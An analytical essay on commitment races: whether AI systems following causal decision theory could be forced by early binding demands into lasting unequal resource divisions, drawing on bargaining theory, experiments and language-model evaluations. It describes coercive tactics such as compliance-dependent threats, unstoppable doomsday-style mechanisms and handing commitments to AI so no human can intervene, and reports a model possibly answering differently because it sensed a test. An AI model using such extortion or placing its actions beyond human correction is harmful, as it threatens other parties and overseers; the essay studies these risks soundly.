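# Whether early commitments against causal AI systems could lock in lasting resource divisions

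## The question, and the ideas it rests on

Bargaining theory is the study of how parties divide something they all want when each prefers a deal to no deal. One of its older results is that a party can gain by giving up its freedom to compromise. If a buyer cannot pay more than a certain price, the seller has to accept that price or lose the sale. Some AI safety researchers worry about what this implies for a world with several powerful AI systems. The worry is easiest to state for systems that follow causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Such a system treats a rival's binding demand as fixed and chooses the best option left, so the first actors to bind themselves might take large shares of the world's resources and keep them.

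Suppose several powerful actors have to divide a resource such as energy, computing power or territory in space. One of them, C, is an AI system that follows causal decision theory, and the others know this because they have studied its code or its past decisions. Another, A, installs a mechanism that will start a ruinous fight unless A receives most of the resource. A then destroys the means of switching the mechanism off and sends C proof of what it has done. C cannot undo any of this, so it must either take the small share or fight. If there are 100 units to divide and a fight is worth only 20 to each side, C does better by accepting even 25. The open question is whether a division reached this way would last for decades or centuries, or whether something would undo it.

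Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. Both agree that, without a deal, each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. Both are cautious about how much they might lose, so they have a reason to divide future resources in advance. If either could bind itself to a demand before talks began, the talks might go very differently.

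### What causal decision theory holds fixed

A decision theory is a rule for ranking the acts open to an agent. Any sensible rule has to count what an act brings about. A student might decide not to study because the effort is wasted if she is going to pass and equally wasted if she is going to fail, forgetting that studying changes her chance of passing. The main theories agree that this is a mistake, but they disagree about cases in which an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

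Among the versions of the causal theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, one of the easiest to read is the formula that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981:

EU(a) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & a)

Here a is an act and EU(a) is its expected utility. Each Kᵢ is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. P(Kᵢ) is the probability the agent gives to that hypothesis, and U(Kᵢ & a) is how good the result would be if the hypothesis were true and the agent did a. The agent averages these values across the hypotheses, giving more weight to the likelier ones, and chooses the act with the highest average. It matters for bargaining that the weights P(Kᵢ) are the same for every act, so the agent never treats doing a as evidence that a convenient hypothesis is true.

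Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe causal decision theory using a diagram of causes and effects. To evaluate an act, one cuts every link to it from its causes, sets the act by hand, and traces its effects. They call the theory the modern academic standard and say it is used under other names in statistics, economics and game theory.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows what this rule holds fixed. An agent faces two boxes and may take the opaque one alone or both. The transparent box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has already guessed the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is there. For a causal agent, taking only the opaque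 box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, because the choice cannot change what the predictor has already done.

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news of having done them would be, so the probability it assigns to the million varies with the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so an evidential agent takes one. Defenders of this choice point out that people who make it tend to leave rich. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, since an agent in front of a full box would still have done better by taking both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can also grant that it is rational, before the predictor guesses, to cultivate a disposition to take one box. A causal agent might therefore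 design a successor that reasons differently from itself, a possibility known as "Son of CDT".

In a third family of theories, called updateless, the agent chooses a whole policy as if it had not yet learned anything about its situation, and then keeps to it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes such an agent as acting the way it would ideally have precommitted to act. This leads to a different choice when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent, on seeing it full, to leave the $1,000 behind. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes, and since the predictor foresees this, they nearly always find the second box empty. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000, so it nearly always finds the million in the second box.

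When C already knows about a binding demand, its situation is closer to the transparent version than to the original, because it can see what it is facing. Evidential agents may therefore be open to much the same pressure as causal agents, which are only the clearest case. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to meet such situations more often than people do, since other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code. Soares and Fallenstein had already pointed out that anyone who can predict that a causal agent will give in has a reason to blackmail it.

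### Commitments and what happens without a deal

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that it can't back out, or would be worse off if it did. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 including the forfeit, so he would rather walk away, and $16,000 really is his final offer.

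The bet is useless if the seller doesn't know about it or thinks it is a bluff. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to believe that the actor will carry it out. Schelling's other buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Once the seller has seen the agent's instructions and knows the board can't meet soon, haggling with the agent is pointless.

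The disagreement outcome is what each party gets if they accept no division. In the sale of the house, the buyer keeps his money and goes on looking, and the seller keeps the house. Suppose the seller would rather keep it than sell for less than $15,000. Every price between $15,000 and $20,000 then leaves both of them better off than no sale, and only the buyer's bet settles which of those prices they agree on. If he had bet on $14,000 instead, there would have been no sale, so even a perfectly credible demand has to leave the other side with something better than the disagreement outcome.

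In the house sale, a court can enforce the bet and the contract, but there might be no such court for powerful AI systems. Arnold and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, use "multipolar" for a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, adds that in a fully multipolar scenario, no outside rule of law can be strongly enforced over all the systems. Leskelä compares this to relations between states, where the lack of reliable ways to commit to peace is a standard explanation for why conflict is so hard to avoid.

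### From Schelling to the commitment race

Schelling's essay centers on the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short memoir from 1993, Schelling recalls that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself. He then kept seeing it in practice during five years of work on the Marshall Plan and in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

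To study the idea in its pure form, Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows the other's limits, the first to make a firm offer wins. The other side gives way because it has what lawyers call the last clear chance, meaning that only it can still prevent a breakdown. Schelling then supposes that the parties bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer at the moment of signing, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign incompatible offers before either letter is delivered, in which case there is no sale. A party known to be out of reach of the post can gain an advantage, since no message can deter it from committing itself.

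Schelling and these ideas soon entered nuclear strategy. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders. Hammond and colleagues use it to show that the ability to commit is dual-use. It can make a peaceful promise believable, but it can equally support extortion or leave nobody able to call off a mistake.

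*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, presents the version of the problem that concerns AI systems most directly. It is about "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether their present options result from somebody's past malice. Causal agents are one kind of consequentialist in this sense. Kokotajlo calls consequentialists both bullies and cowards, because they threaten whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Similarly, when two consequentialists divide a pie, the one that moves first can get much more than the other.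 The result is a commitment race, in which each party gains by binding itself before the others do.

An agent commits "first", in the sense used here, if the other side learns of its commitment before settling its own course. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and at any point it adapts to the commitments it has learned of by then. Clock time is only a helpful way to picture this order. A demand signed in March has no effect on a rival that does not hear of it until June and has bound itself in the meantime. Conversely, if C works out from A's code that A will bind itself next month whatever C does before then, C has a reason to adapt today.

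The race also pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that reflect briefly on game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These two standard formulas for dividing gains can give different answers. Years later the systems meet and are locked into all-out war. Kokotajlo thought such commitments would come more easily to AI systems than to people, because an AI system can alter its own code. He described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", though in 2020 he added that the problem was among the most important things to be thinking about.

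### The argument in five premises

Kokotajlo was mostly concerned with disastrous fights. A race that somebody wins without a fight raises a different concern, lock-in, in which a division very probably persists for a long time even against the wishes of those it disadvantages. The argument that early commitments against causal agents could lead there needs five premises:

1. Some powerful AI systems yield to commitments that others have already made, and their rivals know it.
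2. At least one rival can bind itself to a demand before the others do, in the sense that the others learn of its commitment while they are still free to adapt to it.
3. The targets have good reason to believe the commitment, and the rival is able to carry it out.
4. The share that the rival wins survives later attempts to renegotiate it, as well as the arrival of newcomers who took no part in the original division.
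5. The targets do not acquire a resistant disposition in time, meaning a settled policy of refusing some demands even when giving in would pay at that moment.

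## Why a causal agent yields to a commitment already made

An example illustrates the reasoning behind premise 1. A and C have 100 units to divide. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 30 units whoever wins, so a fight is worth only ½ × 100 − 30 = 20 units to each.

A fight destroys 60 units in all, so both sides prefer any division that gives each more than 20, including an equal split, to fighting. A and C are equally strong and stand to lose the same amount, so if neither had made a commitment beforehand, 50 each would be the obvious settlement.

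Now suppose A moves first, setting its mechanism to demand 75 and sending C the proof. Accepting would bring C 25 and fighting would bring it 20, so C accepts. C would have preferred the equal split, but nothing it can do now would cause A to have demanded less. A could have demanded more, such as 79, because C accepts any demand that leaves it more than 20. At 80 C is indifferent, and above 80 it would rather fight.

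Without the mechanism, A's demand would not be credible. If C refused while A was still free to choose, A would take a compromise worth perhaps 50 over a fight worth 20. C's answer therefore depends on p, the probability it assigns to A having really given up that freedom. Suppose that a bluffing A would fall back on the equal split. Refusing is then worth 20p + 50(1 − p) to C, and accepting is worth 25, so C accepts only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. The threshold rises with the size of the demand, from one third for a demand of 60 to about 97% for a demand of 79.

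These calculations also leave out later encounters. A causal agent considers everything its refusal would cause, including the effect on later rivals. By refusing, C loses 5 units today. If the refusal persuades a later rival to accept an equal split instead of demanding 75, C gains 25. Provided that C survives the fight, it should refuse if the chance of persuading the later rival is greater than one in five.

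In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo doubts that this concern for reputation would protect powerful AI systems, since they might not believe that other powerful agents are around to exploit a show of weakness. He adds that repeated interaction would not guarantee protection either. According to the folk theorem of game theory, repeated games have many stable outcomes, and in some of them the first to commit still controls what the others do.

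### Threats that depend on the target paying

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case called Counterfactual Blackmail, in which an agent is blackmailed because it is the kind of agent that gives in. An AI agent has grown rich on the stock market. An AI researcher, known for honesty and for skill at predicting AI systems, obtains the agent's source code and can work out exactly what it would do. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, during which the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only if almost sure that the agent will pay.

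Suppose the agent is causal and the virus is already out. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so the agent pays. The researcher foresaw this from the agent's code and released the virus to collect the money. If the code had belonged to an agent that would refuse to pay, the researcher would not have released the virus, and the agent would have lost nothing.

A causal agent can follow this reasoning as well as anyone. If it had to design an agent for a world with such researchers in it, it would design one that refuses, and it would pay for the chance to bind itself to refusal before anybody stole its code. But once it sees the virus, it pays. (In a variant called Retro Blackmail, where the researcher already has the original code, a causal agent would even turn down the chance to adopt a policy of refusal.)

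The researcher is making a compliance-dependent threat, one that an actor makes only if it predicts that the target will give in. A's demand for 75 could be the same kind of threat, or it could be an unconditional demand, which A would insist on whatever it expected C to do. The two differ in what C would have received if A had known that C refuses such demands. The table shows C's share in each case, assuming A predicts C correctly.

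| | A binds itself only if it predicts that C will yield | A binds itself whatever C is like |
|---|---|---|
| C is an agent that yields | 25 | 25 |
| C is an agent that refuses | 50 | 20 |

Being an agent that refuses gains C 25 units against a compliance-dependent threat but loses it 5 against an unconditional demand. Once the mechanism is running, however, C faces the same choice between 25 and 20 units in both cases. C may be unable to tell which kind of demand it faces, and an A that was only making a threat would have every reason to present it as unconditional.

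An actor might make an unconditional demand because it can't reliably tell which targets would yield. Suppose a fraction f of the agents A might meet would yield to a demand for 75. Binding itself in advance gives A an expected 75f + 20(1 − f), compared with 50 from an equal split. A does better with the demand if f is above 30/55, or about 55%, as long as the other side has not bound itself to a demand of its own in the meantime. Above that threshold, A can bind itself without examining any targets, though it will sometimes meet one that refuses, and both sides will then have to fight.

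### How far the weakness is special to causal agents

An evidential agent in C's place would do the same. Soares and Fallenstein point out that causal and evidential agents both update on their observations before they choose. Once an evidential agent has seen A's proof, it expects 25 given that it accepts and 20 given that it refuses, so it accepts. It also pays in Counterfactual Blackmail once the virus has been released.

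The ordinary rational player of game theory, who cares only about his own payoff and reasons backwards from the last move, also yields to a commitment already made. In the ultimatum game, the textbook case, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with whatever they get without a deal. The second player gains by accepting even a tiny share, so the proposer can keep almost everything. Once A's mechanism is running, C is in the second player's position.

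Even an updateless agent sometimes yields. Because it chooses its policy in advance, it refuses to pay the researcher. But if it is sure that A would have made the demand to anyone, a policy of refusing earns it 20 and a policy of yielding earns it 25, so it yields like the others. It refuses only to the extent that it expects a policy of refusal to prevent some demands.

Causal agents behave differently from evidential agents when they have to answer before they know whether there is a commitment. Suppose that A commits only if it predicts that C will give way, and that its predictions are right 90% of the time. C must send its final answer, either accepting 25 or holding out for half, before it learns whether A has committed. An evidential agent in C's position counts its own answer as evidence about what A did, so it holds out, because it values holding out at 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47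 and giving way at 25.

A causal agent has to judge both answers using the same probability that A has bound itself. If it expects to give way, it will put that probability at 90%. Holding out is then worth only 23, so it gives way. If it had expected to hold out, it would have put the probability at 10%, and holding out would have looked better. Either expectation confirms itself, so the outcome depends on which one the agent starts with. An agent with a long record of giving way will probably continue to do so.

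A causal agent is therefore special in a fairly narrow way. It never treats its own refusal as a sign that nobody has made a commitment against it. This makes no difference when it has already seen the commitment, and it then yields for the same reason most other agents would.

The same trait sometimes protects a causal agent. In Evidential Blackmail, another case from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is coming and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher writes to ask for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. An evidential agent that gets the letter pays, because paying would be a sign that there is no scandal. A causal agent refuses, because paying cannot prevent one. On average, the evidential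 agent loses about $100 million and the causal agent loses $600,000, the expected cost of the scandal.

Causal agents can also lose money when nobody is threatening them. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. She has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. If she is right 75% of the time, a causal agent buys a box and loses 25 cents on average, although it could have lost nothing by declining.

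### What people do when they can bind themselves

By the same backward reasoning, anyone who can bind himself before an ultimatum game should take nearly everything. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested this on 288 students in Jena, Germany, who played in pairs for 12 euros a round. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. A third of the students played the plain ultimatum game. Another third played a version in which the responder could first bind herself to a minimum share, which the proposer saw before making an offer. The rest played a version in which both players could bind themselves at the same time. Everyone played 16 rounds, each against a different partner.

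A responder who can bind herself should demand 10 euros, since the proposer will get 2 whether or not they agree. No responder made that demand. Their demands averaged about 6.4 euros across the two versions with commitment, and the most common demand was exactly half. In the 100-unit example, that average would mean A demanding about 54 units when A could have had 79.

Commitment still helped the responders. They earned 1.24 euros more per round than responders in the plain game, and by the last round the gap was over 2 euros. But even when only they could commit, they earned only about as much as the proposers. In the last rounds, the chance of a deal was also more than 20 percentage points higher in the versions with commitment than in the plain game.

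The students were capable of driving a hard bargain, as the proposers in the plain game showed. These proposers had almost exactly the same incentives as responders who could bind themselves, but they demanded much more. They kept 10 euros or more on 39 occasions, and their demands rose about three times as fast with experience. Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that a simple dislike of unequal outcomes can't fully explain the responders' restraint, because it would have restrained both groups.

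Chlaß and Miettinen favour two other explanations. One is reciprocity. People become less generous, or even spiteful, towards someone who has cut off their better options, so a responder who expects this asks for no more than half. The other is equality of opportunity. People care about how much real choice each side has, as well as how much money it ends up with. Chlaß and Miettinen also tested the students' moral reasoning, and the style of argument that goes with equality of opportunity was associated with the behaviour this explanation predicts.

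It is hard to say how much of this carries over to AI systems. Because a computer enforced the commitments, the results show what people do when they are certain a commitment will hold. But no responder demanded 10 euros, so the results don't show whether proposers would have given in to such a demand. The stakes were also tiny. And the restraint came from the responders, who made the commitments, apparently because they cared about fairness or expected proposers to resent an unfair demand. If C cares only about its share and A knows it, A has no resentment to fear and could safely ask for 79. The results would be more relevant if AI systems had absorbed human ideas of fairness from their training data, or if the people directing them insisted on them.

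### How current language models reason about such cases

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about problems resembling Newcomb's. Some questions test capability, such as whether a model can work out what a causal agent would do in a given situation. Others test attitude, meaning what the model itself would choose where causal and evidential agents would choose differently. Models that did better on the capability questions also tended to favor evidential decision theory more.

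One sample question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) is about two exact copies of an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Another asks whether someone about to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem should buy a sleep mask and wear it. An evidential agent that can't see inside the boxes will take only one of them, and a predictor that foresees this will fill it. The agent gains by not knowing, like Schelling's bargainer who can't be reached by mail. The mask wouldn't help a causal agent, because it takes both boxes either way.

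Later models have become very good at the capability questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a benchmark with 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the capability questions right, whereas random guessing would get 40%. The strongest models evidently know what a causal agent would do in these cases, but their capability scores don't show whether they would do the same.

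A 2025 blog post, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, reports that all the leading models its author tried recommended taking one box. The author warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its real ones and that different wording might change the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a rerun of the 2024 questions on recent Claude models. The company found the same link between capability and evidential attitudes, and also found that a model sided more with evidential decision theory when it had more computation available for thinking.

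Anthropic then looked at how Mythos 5 reached its answers. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what functional decision theory or one of its relatives would recommend. Functional decision theory is one of the updateless theories. An agent following it considers what would happen if its whole decision procedure gave a different output, including wherever others are running or predicting that procedure. In 90 of the transcripts, Mythos 5 concluded that functional and evidential decision theory agreed, and it always gave their answer rather than the causal one. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory agreed with causal decision theory and not with evidential, and it gave the functional answer in 10 of them.

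Neither group of transcripts covers C's situation, although Mythos 5 might be a poor target for blackmail if these answers reflected how it would behave under pressure. Once they have seen a compliance-dependent threat, causal and evidential agents both yield, and only a functional or updateless agent refuses. A model could therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem every time and still accept 25 units from A, as an evidential agent would.

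In one of the transcripts, Mythos 5 refuses to pay a blackmailer. But the case is a renamed version of Evidential Blackmail, in which a causal agent would also refuse. The model also recognised the problem, named the paper it thought was the source, and noted the expected answer. This looks more like a good exam answer than a decision about $100 million. Anthropic says the result may partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested.

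Further training might also change these attitudes. Anthropic cites an argument that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, could push models towards causal decision theory. Many reinforcement learning algorithms strengthen whichever actions cause the system to receive more reward, which is close to how a causal agent ranks its options.

### Whether a rival could tell in advance

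The other half of premise 1 is that rivals know which systems would yield. In principle this can be easy. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Even people are fairly predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

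A rival might not need a causal agent's code to predict what it will do. Some defenders of causal decision theory answer Oesterheld and Conitzer by supposing that the buyer can make himself unpredictable, say by tossing a coin. C has no reason to toss one, because 25 is better than 20. Anyone who knows C's decision theory, its values and its view of the fight can therefore work out its choice.

A rival with a copy of a language model could present the demand to it a thousand times and count how often it gave in. This would be much better evidence than a benchmark score, but it could still mislead, because the model's response might depend on the wording, how long it had to think, or whether it realised it was being tested. For a demand of 75, though, A's prediction that C will yield only needs to be right somewhat more than half the time.

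C's own view of the odds may be harder to discover. C accepts 25 because it gives itself a 50% chance of winning the fight. If it put its chance at 60%, the fight would be worth 30 to it, and it would refuse whatever decision theory it followed. C would refuse a demand for 75 if it put its chance above 55%, but it would refuse a demand for 60 only if it put its chance above 70%. An actor unsure of its rival's confidence therefore has a reason to demand less.

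## Who gets what when several parties commit

With more than two claimants, a party can give in to one rival while pressing another for concessions. Suppose A, B and C have 100 units to divide. Each can block any deal, and each expects only 10 units if talks fail. An equal division would give them about 33 each. A first binds itself to demanding 60 and sends the others proof. B studies the proof, then binds itself to demanding 25. C, the causal agent, can accept the remaining 15 or expect 10 if talks fail, so it accepts the 15.

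Compared with an equal division, A has gained about 27 units, 18 from C and 8 from B. B has therefore lost to A while also taking advantage of C. B could have pressed C harder, since C would accept anything above 10, but B would still have ended up with less than 30. B could have recovered its full equal share at C's expense only if A had demanded no more than about 57. If A had demanded 79, B could have got no more than 11, and committing second would have gained it almost nothing.

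A has reasons not to go that far. A larger demand leaves B and C less room to agree with each other, and if B misjudges what C will accept, everyone gets 10, including A. A also needs both of them to yield. It gets 60 if they do, 10 if either refuses, and 33 if it never makes the demand, so it should bind itself only if the chance that both yield is above 47%. If B and C are equally likely to yield and decide independently, each must be at least 68% likely to yield. With five rivals who are each 90% likely to yield, the chance that all of them do is only 59%. Knowing that C is a causal agent is not enough for A, because a single other claimant disposed to resist can make the demand fail.

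Dealing with two rivals at once can also weaken a party that relies on its reputation instead of a mechanism. In the standard two-party models, players who might be stubborn get better terms. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) shows that this advantage can become a disadvantage for a central player who bargains with two opponents at once and has a single reputation to maintain with both.

### Demands made in ignorance of each other

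B took only 25 because it had already seen A's proof. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes how two AI systems could clash without such knowledge. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Like Schelling's bargainers who write letters, both may commit before either learns of the other's demand. Hammond and colleagues point out that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene. This gives actors a reason to hand the commitment over to an AI agent, and doing so would make such a clash hard to call off.

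In the 100-unit example with two parties, if both demand 60, they fight, and the fight is worth 20 to each. The rival binds itself to the same demand at the same time with probability r. A party that binds itself to 60 therefore expects 60(1 − r) + 20r. If it stays flexible, it gets 50 against a flexible rival and 40 against one that has bound itself, so it expects 50(1 − r) + 40r. Binding itself is better if r is below one third.

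Larger demands call for less caution. If both sides are considering a demand for 75, each does better by binding itself as long as r, the probability that the other side binds itself, is below five sixths. A fight is worth 20 whatever the demands, and a flexible party facing a demand for 75 gets only 25, so it has little to lose by risking a fight. In the three stable patterns, only A binds itself, only C does, or each does so with probability five sixths. In the third, they fight about 69% of the time.

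In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) found a similar pattern when the parties choose how much to demand and binding themselves slightly reduces their payoff. They eliminated every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and repeated this until no more could be eliminated. If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain: one side gets the entire surplus, the other side does, or conflict is highly likely.

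Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, explains why moderate demands disappear. Suppose that two flexible parties would split 100 units equally and that a breakdown leaves both with nothing. A party that binds itself to demanding half or less wastes money, because staying flexible is free and at least as good. Any party that binds itself will therefore demand more than half. It could demand 60, or it could randomize, demanding all 100 with probability 60% and staying flexible otherwise. Against a flexible rival, demanding 60 brings 60, while randomizing brings 80 on average. Against a rival that has bound itself, demanding 60 always causes a breakdown, while randomizing sometimes leaves the party free to take whatever remains. Randomizing is better in both cases, and the same reasoning rules out every other demand between half and everything.

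Unreliable commitments change the result. If each attempt to commit succeeds only with probability q, only one outcome remains in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. Both sides try to commit, and they clash if both succeed, which happens with probability q². If attempts work 90% of the time, conflict occurs in 81% of cases, and in another 18% one side, determined by chance, takes everything. The slight chance that A's mechanism will fail gives C a reason to install its own, since C wins everything if A's fails and C's holds.

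Other assumptions lead to less conflict. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models a party's ability to commit as coming from the loss it takes when it concedes, which depends on what it has demanded. In this model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. As the losses from conceding become very large, the model predicts a single division, which shares out the gains in fixed proportions.

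Pei's own model repeats the bargaining many times, and each division becomes the precedent that applies the next time neither side commits. If the parties are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, they can settle into demanding exactly half almost every time. A party that stayed flexible would avoid that loss, but its rival could take everything and turn that into the precedent. But in the same equilibria, a party whose precedent gives it close to the whole surplus can expect to keep receiving nearly all of it.

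The students in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment also tended towards equal demands. In theory, proposers had nothing to gain from committing when they could do so at the same time as responders, but many committed anyway and demanded half. Responders also kept their demands closer to half than when only they could commit. Two demands for half are compatible, so people who share a sense of the obvious division can commit without seeing each other's demands at little risk. Kokotajlo's two AI systems lacked that shared sense because they used different formulas for fairness.

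### Whether a deal can leave someone out

*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) studies groups of three or more. In each round, every party may declare a minimum share, and each declaration becomes binding with the same probability. A party drawn at random proposes a division and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, the commitments lapse and a new round begins, but the delay makes the prize worth less.

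If a deal requires everyone's agreement, there is always an equilibrium in which each party makes the largest demand that could succeed, betting that everyone else's commitment will fail. In that equilibrium, if each commitment has a 50% chance of binding, three parties reach a deal in 50% of rounds, five in 19%, and ten in about 1%.

More reliable commitments make this equilibrium much worse. Suppose three parties' declarations bind 90% of the time, and each round of delay reduces the value by a tenth. They then have less than a 3% chance of agreeing in any given round. The party whose commitment eventually stands alone gets 87 of the 100 units being divided, and the other two get about 7 each. But at the outset each party can expect only about 7.5 units, because delay destroys more than three quarters of the value on average.

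Three parties can also demand exactly a third each and agree at once, but this is stable only if declarations bind at least 63% of the time. Below that threshold, a party gains by demanding more and hoping that another party's commitment fails. The threshold rises with the number of parties.

The delay disappears if a deal can go ahead without one of the parties. A proposer then seeks votes from the parties that will accept the least and passes over any party that has committed to demanding a large share. The parties undercut one another until none demands more than it could get by waiting, and they agree in the first round. The division can still be very unequal. With three parties, majority voting and equal losses from delay, the proposer keeps 70 units, gives 30 to one of the others and leaves the third with nothing.

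In one set of 18 games played by language models in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), requiring unanimity instead of a majority reduced harmful exclusion by about 42 percentage points. But the models also missed deals that would have benefited everyone. In a separate comparison of 60 games under unanimity, adding counts to the displayed information let such a deal pass in 26 games where it otherwise failed, and made it fail in only one where it otherwise passed. The missed deals therefore seem to reflect poor understanding more than hard bargaining, which makes them weak evidence for Miettinen and Vanberg's mechanism.

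NATO gives each member a formal veto over new members, and Miettinen and Vanberg cite the Turkish president's tough public stance on the Finnish and Swedish applications as an aggressive commitment. Powerful actors dividing resources may have no voting rule, in which case an actor's only veto is its ability to ruin whatever the others agree on. In the three-claimant example, A's demand leaves B and C with 40 units between them. They could ignore A and divide the whole 100 themselves, and they would be better off if they lost less than 60 to A's retaliation.

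Actors with weapons that nobody can defend against are therefore in much the same position as parties who must all agree, so their aggressive commitments risk long delays or war. If B and C can protect what they hold, or can divide the resource piece by piece, the situation is closer to majority voting, and A's commitment gives them a reason to shut A out. C kept 15 units only because it could block the deal. If it were too weak to do so, A and B could also shut it out and leave it with nothing, whatever decision theory it followed.

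In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, all parties commit at the same time, and their commitments last for one round. An actor with a lasting commitment that everyone else had already seen would be in a stronger position than any of those parties, provided the others could not proceed without that actor.

### Commitments that last for one round

How long a commitment lasts affects who benefits from it. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models two parties who take turns making offers. Before each offer, each party can commit to accept no less than a certain share, though committing slightly reduces its payoff. If the offer fails, these commitments lapse and the parties swap roles.

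Without commitments, the party that makes the first offer has the advantage. If each round of delay shrinks the value by a tenth, that party gets about 53 of 100 units and the other gets 47. One-round commitments that only slightly reduce a party's payoff reverse these shares. Miettinen and Perea call this a second-mover advantage, where "second" refers to the order of the offers, since both parties choose their commitments simultaneously.

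The proposer has no reason to pay for a commitment, because it can see the responder's minimum and decide whether to meet it. The responder knows this, so it sets its minimum at the most the proposer would concede rather than wait for the next round. If commitments are possible only in the first round, the responder gets even more, 57 units.

These advantages are small compared with A's 75 units in the original example, and they shrink as the parties become more patient. If each round reduces the value by only 1%, the two shares differ by half a unit. A party can wait for a short commitment to lapse, but it may lose the entire deal if it refuses a long-lasting one. To take a large share by committing early, a party therefore needs a commitment that outlasts the other side's willingness to wait.

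Among current AI agents, the advantage of opening a negotiation depends on the kind of contract. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports negotiations in which the same player always went first. That player got about 60% of the points when the contracts divided points, even on game boards that did not favour it. When the contracts covered tile trades, the split was close to equal, even on boards that favoured that player.

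### Commitments that depend on other commitments

A party can also make its commitment depend on what others have committed to. A shop does this when it advertises a product for $500 and promises to match any competitor's price. Such promises can be circular. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids this problem by letting each commitment respond to the other commitment itself, as if the shops responded to the text of each other's advertisements rather than to the resulting prices.

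Conditional commitments can sustain cooperation, as in a divorce where both spouses can hire lawyers. A tough lawyer always fights, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights anyone else. It is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, because a spouse who switched to a tough one would start a fight. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that unconditional commitments cannot produce mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player is bound to cooperate whatever the other does, the other still gains by defecting.

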